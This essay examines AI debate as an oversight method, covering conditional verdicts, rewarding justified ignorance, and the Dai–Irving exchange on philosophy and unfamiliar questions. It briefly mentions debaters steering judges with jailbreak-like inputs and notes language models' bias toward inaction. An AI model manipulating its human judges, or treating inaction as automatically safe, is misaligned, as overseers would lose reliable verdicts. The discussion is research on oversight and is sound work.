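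That equivalence also lets debaters mislead readers. "If it is wrong to push the man, the theory is false" and "If the theory is true, it is right to push the man" are logically equivalent once both sides agree that pushing maximises well-being. But many readers will take the first as a refutation of the theory and the second as a surprising consequence of it. A debater who chooses the phrasing can leave readers to assume that the "if" clause is true. Publishing the verdict in both forms would reduce this effect.

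A condition can also be so strong that the verdict is empty. If the root question had been whether it is wrong to push the man, Alice could have offered "If it is wrong, it is wrong." The judge would have to accept this, and nobody would learn anything. So the rules must require the condition to be easier to assess than the root question, or at least different from it. In a debate about a general theory, a verdict about a single case usually meets this requirement, but when the root question is itself about the case, the requirement may be impossible to meet.

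A person who is already sure about the push can apply a conditional verdict at once, and a person who isn't sure learns from it what to think about next. But a conditional verdict isn't enough for someone who has to act before settling the condition. An AI system that had to choose a policy today, for example, would also need a rule for what to do about the condition.

### Rewarding a debater for justified ignorance

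Irving and colleagues expected some questions to be too hard for debate, because the debaters don't know the answer or because the argument would take too long. They proposed that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In the vacation debate, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare with any confidence. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali. He would win only if Alice couldn't answer with an advantage of Alaska that the judge finds incomparable to it.

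They illustrate such an argument with a game. Suppose the question is who wins from a certain position, and the debate can last only 100 moves. Alice claims that the game will go on too long to tell. The debaters then play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that they could reach an answer. If he doesn't, Alice has justified her claim. She can't justify it just by showing that some lines of play are very long, because Bob may be able to win without entering them.

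In the footbridge debate, Bob could change his answer at the start from "the theory is true" to "this case can't tell us". He would argue that philosophers are divided, that people's answers depend on whether someone uses their own muscle force, and that nobody can test the reaction against anything else. Alice would then have to find a reason that settles the matter. Or she could avoid the difficult line, as Bob did in the game, by refuting the theory with another case whose verdict Bob accepts. It would then no longer matter that the footbridge case is unresolved.

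Irving and colleagues warn that debate is useless if a debater can escape every question by pleading ignorance. Some of Bob's reasons apply very widely. His point that nobody can independently test the reaction to the footbridge also applies to the judgement that it is wrong to torture someone for fun. If a judge accepts "nobody can know" 70% of the time, whatever the question, debaters will prefer it to any definite answer that would win less often, including many true ones.

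Alice can test whether Bob's argument proves too much by asking whether it would also justify ignorance about torture. If it would, and the judge won't accept that conclusion, the judge should reject the argument. Bob would then be left with the reasons particular to the footbridge case, such as the effect of muscular force, which are the ones worth debating.

Irving and colleagues say they would notice if debaters admitted ignorance so often that debate became useless, but they might not notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance and its opponent couldn't win by pointing this out. Moral cases seem especially prone to this failure, because a judge who is horrified by the push may not reward Bob for calling it an open question, however good his argument is.

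Researchers could instead decide in advance which questions people can't judge. Irving and colleagues mention that knowing this might be enough. For example, the judge would have to abstain whenever a leaf claim belonged to a type on which people's answers changed with the wording. Debaters could not persuade the judge to ignore a list of such types, but a losing debater could steer the debate towards a claim of a listed type and get a draw. Irving's later protocol, which lets Bob overrule a small share of the human answers, similarly leaves questions open and has the same weakness if that share is too large.

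### When doing nothing is not neutral

An AI system that abstains still has to behave in some way. Irving and Askell argue that aligning AI doesn't require an answer to every question. If a system recognises that a decision depends on a disagreement between people, it can look for an action that is reasonable whoever is right, or hand the matter back to people for more deliberation. Before a decision that might be catastrophic, it can wait and gather more data. They believe that inaction is usually a safe fallback, because it leaves us where we would have been without a powerful AI system.

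Their own counterexample is a driver whose brakes fail with an obstacle ahead, who may not know whether to swerve left or right but has to choose immediately. The footbridge is another. If the judge abstains and the person on the bridge therefore does nothing, five people die and the man lives, as would have happened if Alice had won. The judge hasn't ruled on the theory, but the fallback leads to the act Alice argued for. Language models already prefer inaction more than people do, so a system that treated inaction as the safe choice would add to that bias.

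Real decisions usually offer more options than the trolley case. Someone on an actual bridge could shout a warning or look for another way to stop the trolley, which would be reasonable on either view. Philosophers rule these options out so that the case tests a principle, but debaters working on a practical question could put them back.

Delay is most attractive when a mistake would be permanent and waiting does little harm, and less attractive when other people are acting in the meantime. If a company pauses a decision about its AI system but its competitors have similar systems, the world still has powerful AI. The safety of a default therefore has to be argued for each particular decision, and that argument could itself end in a contested claim.

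### Philosophy as a way of handling unfamiliar questions

How much is lost when a judge abstains depends on how many important questions end in a contested claim. Wei Dai argued about this with Irving, who was by then at the UK AI Security Institute, in the comments on the 2025 post in which Buhl and colleagues presented their safety case.

Dai was concerned about out-of-distribution questions, which are unlike those the judge has learned from. According to his post *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, machine-learning systems tend to extrapolate more or less at random when they face such questions. People, however, sometimes notice that a question is unfamiliar and feel confused, as they might when they first ask whether insects deserve moral concern. They can then reason about how to extend what they already think. Dai suggests that philosophy does this for us, and that it may be a slow way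 of solving problems of any kind.

Dai pointed out that debaters could lead judges to unfamiliar questions during training as well as in later use. A person who has never considered a type of question may give a confused answer or need a long time to reason about it, and a debate leaves little time for that. A debater might even find a strange input that works on people the way a "jailbreak" makes a language model abandon its rules.

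Irving broadly agreed. He hoped to find protocols that assume people are usually right on familiar questions and report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from them. If too many of the questions that matter were unfamiliar, he said, the protocol would not be competitive, meaning that people would get more out of less careful systems. He also suggested writing a formal specification of part of a subject, which people would check while the questions were still familiar. Later debates could then consult the specification more and people less.

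Dai doubted this would work for philosophy, because nobody can quickly become confident that a formalisation is correct. Proposals in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, had looked good at first but turned out to be flawed. So had Solomonoff induction, an idealised mathematical method of prediction. Irving answered that both are still useful within limits, like Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works very well for most purposes.

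Dai then raised a more basic worry, that the conclusions people reach in philosophy depend on the path they take to them. He thought people are prone to accept bad arguments and hard to talk out of them afterwards. He cited the split between the analytic and continental traditions, and the confident disagreements among academic philosophers, who rarely change their minds. He hoped that people make progress over the long run if left to themselves, but thought the process too fragile to withstand much pressure from something optimising for a result. As for Newton, he thought an AI system that had learned to answer every physics question with Newtonian mechanics would be a disaster, particularly if it had adversaries.

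Irving developed the comparison in reply. Suppose people have theory A, which fails in some extreme conditions, and AI systems have discovered a better theory, B, which debate can't teach us. We still know roughly where people have tested A, so debaters could show that a question lies outside the range in which we have reason to trust A. The judge would then abstain for that specific reason. This would limit what the system could do for us, since we couldn't use B. Irving thought we might be able to live with that limit, unless success required B, for example because rival AI systems were competing and B gave one of them a decisive edge.

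His proposal is a precise form of justified ignorance, and it is easier to apply in physics than in ethics. Physicists can list the speeds and distances at which they have tested a theory. The nearest equivalent for moral judgement may be the range of cases in which people's answers are stable and widely shared. A debate could then conclude with the finding that people in 42 countries judge the push less acceptable than throwing the switch, but that their judgements don't determine whether the push is permissible. That would be much more informative than "we don't know". But it would show only how far people agree, whereas an experiment that confirms Newton's prediction is evidence of more than agreement. Dai also thought that Irving made decision theory look much less confusing than it is by describing it as a field where the old theories have known failures and the new ones lack a clear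 winner.

### Answers that are expensive and answers that do not exist

Another commenter thought that Dai had combined two problems. Some questions have a true answer that takes a great deal of work to find. This is a difficulty for debate, but it should also arise in technical subjects, probably sooner, so there is no special reason to focus on philosophy. Other questions have no true answer, and people have to deliberate until they discover what they want to do. The commenter put ethics and decision theory in this group. The commenter agreed that choosing the wrong way to deliberate could waste most of the value of the future, but considered this a separate problem from making debate work.

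If a contested question has an answer that would take more work to find, the judge should abstain until someone can do that work. If the question has no answer, more work may never produce a verdict that everyone has reason to accept, and a conditional verdict or an openly reported vote would be more honest. The judge can't tell from the leaf claim which kind of question it is. Whether "it is wrong to push him" has a right answer depends on metaethics, so someone would have to settle that debate first. If a debate about AI research policy turns into one about values halfway through, the protocol still needs some rule for what the judge does next.

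*Building AIs that do human like philosophy* describes how we can be confident about a concept in familiar cases but become less sure how it applies as we extend it to stranger ones, where even the standards for consistency come into question. In many such cases there may be no objectively correct extension. Good philosophy sometimes changes our judgements about familiar cases too, as when someone who thought it was fine to eat meat decides that it is wrong. Requiring judges to trust common judgements and abstain elsewhere would protect them from bad arguments about strange cases, but it would also block that kind of correction.

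### Whether AI systems could become better judges

All four rules take the judge's philosophical ability as given. In *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview from the research organisation Forethought, Dai discusses whether AI systems' wisdom will inevitably lag behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for Forethought, and estimates a 60% chance or so that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks AI systems will probably get closer to the answers than we do, even if they don't find them.

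One of its arguments is an analogy with people, who know many things that nobody can verify directly, for example that stars still exist after moving beyond the part of the universe we can see. Evolution gave us this ability without selecting for it, so systems that people deliberately train to think clearly might do better. Philosophy also needs few physical experiments, so progress could be fast. A world with superintelligent AI would have an enormous amount of intellectual labour to spend on designing better methods.

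Bentham's Bulldog describes a process, similar to debate, in which philosophers grade AI systems somewhat better at philosophy than themselves, those systems grade the next generation, and so on. This could work because good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce. The graders would mark the quality of the reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusion. In the footbridge debate, they could reward Alice for a sharp distinction between pushing and switching and Bob for a strong objection to it, then give them equal marks. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this could happen at every level, with the ideal Kantian philosopher no better or worse than the ideal utilitarian. The process would then produce excellent debaters without deciding which of them is right.

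Carl Shulman proposes another plan, in which developers train several AI systems to reason in different ways. One might give intuitions a lot of weight, while another might prefer simple theories. The developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science and forecasting, and trust the best one on the rest. In the footbridge case, the answer could depend on how much weight a system gives to intuitions, so a principled way to set that weight would help. But the test would only show how much weight to give intuitions about subjects like mathematics or world events. The plan works only if that calibration carries over to philosophical intuitions, and Sosa and Cummins disagreed about whether anyone can calibrate those. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that it might not carry over, and that a system may need the right moral intuitions to begin with.

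If very different methods lead to the same answer, the essay counts that as evidence that they are tracking the truth. This is the panel rule with AI systems as the members, and it works only to the extent that their errors are independent. The essay also expects AI systems to pick up many human intuitions from their training text, and uses this to answer the worry that a system without feelings couldn't understand why pain is bad. But if the systems inherit our reaction to the push, their agreement about it adds little to a survey of people. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the systems had started from different intuitions, or had all moved away from the usual human answer for reasons a judge could follow.
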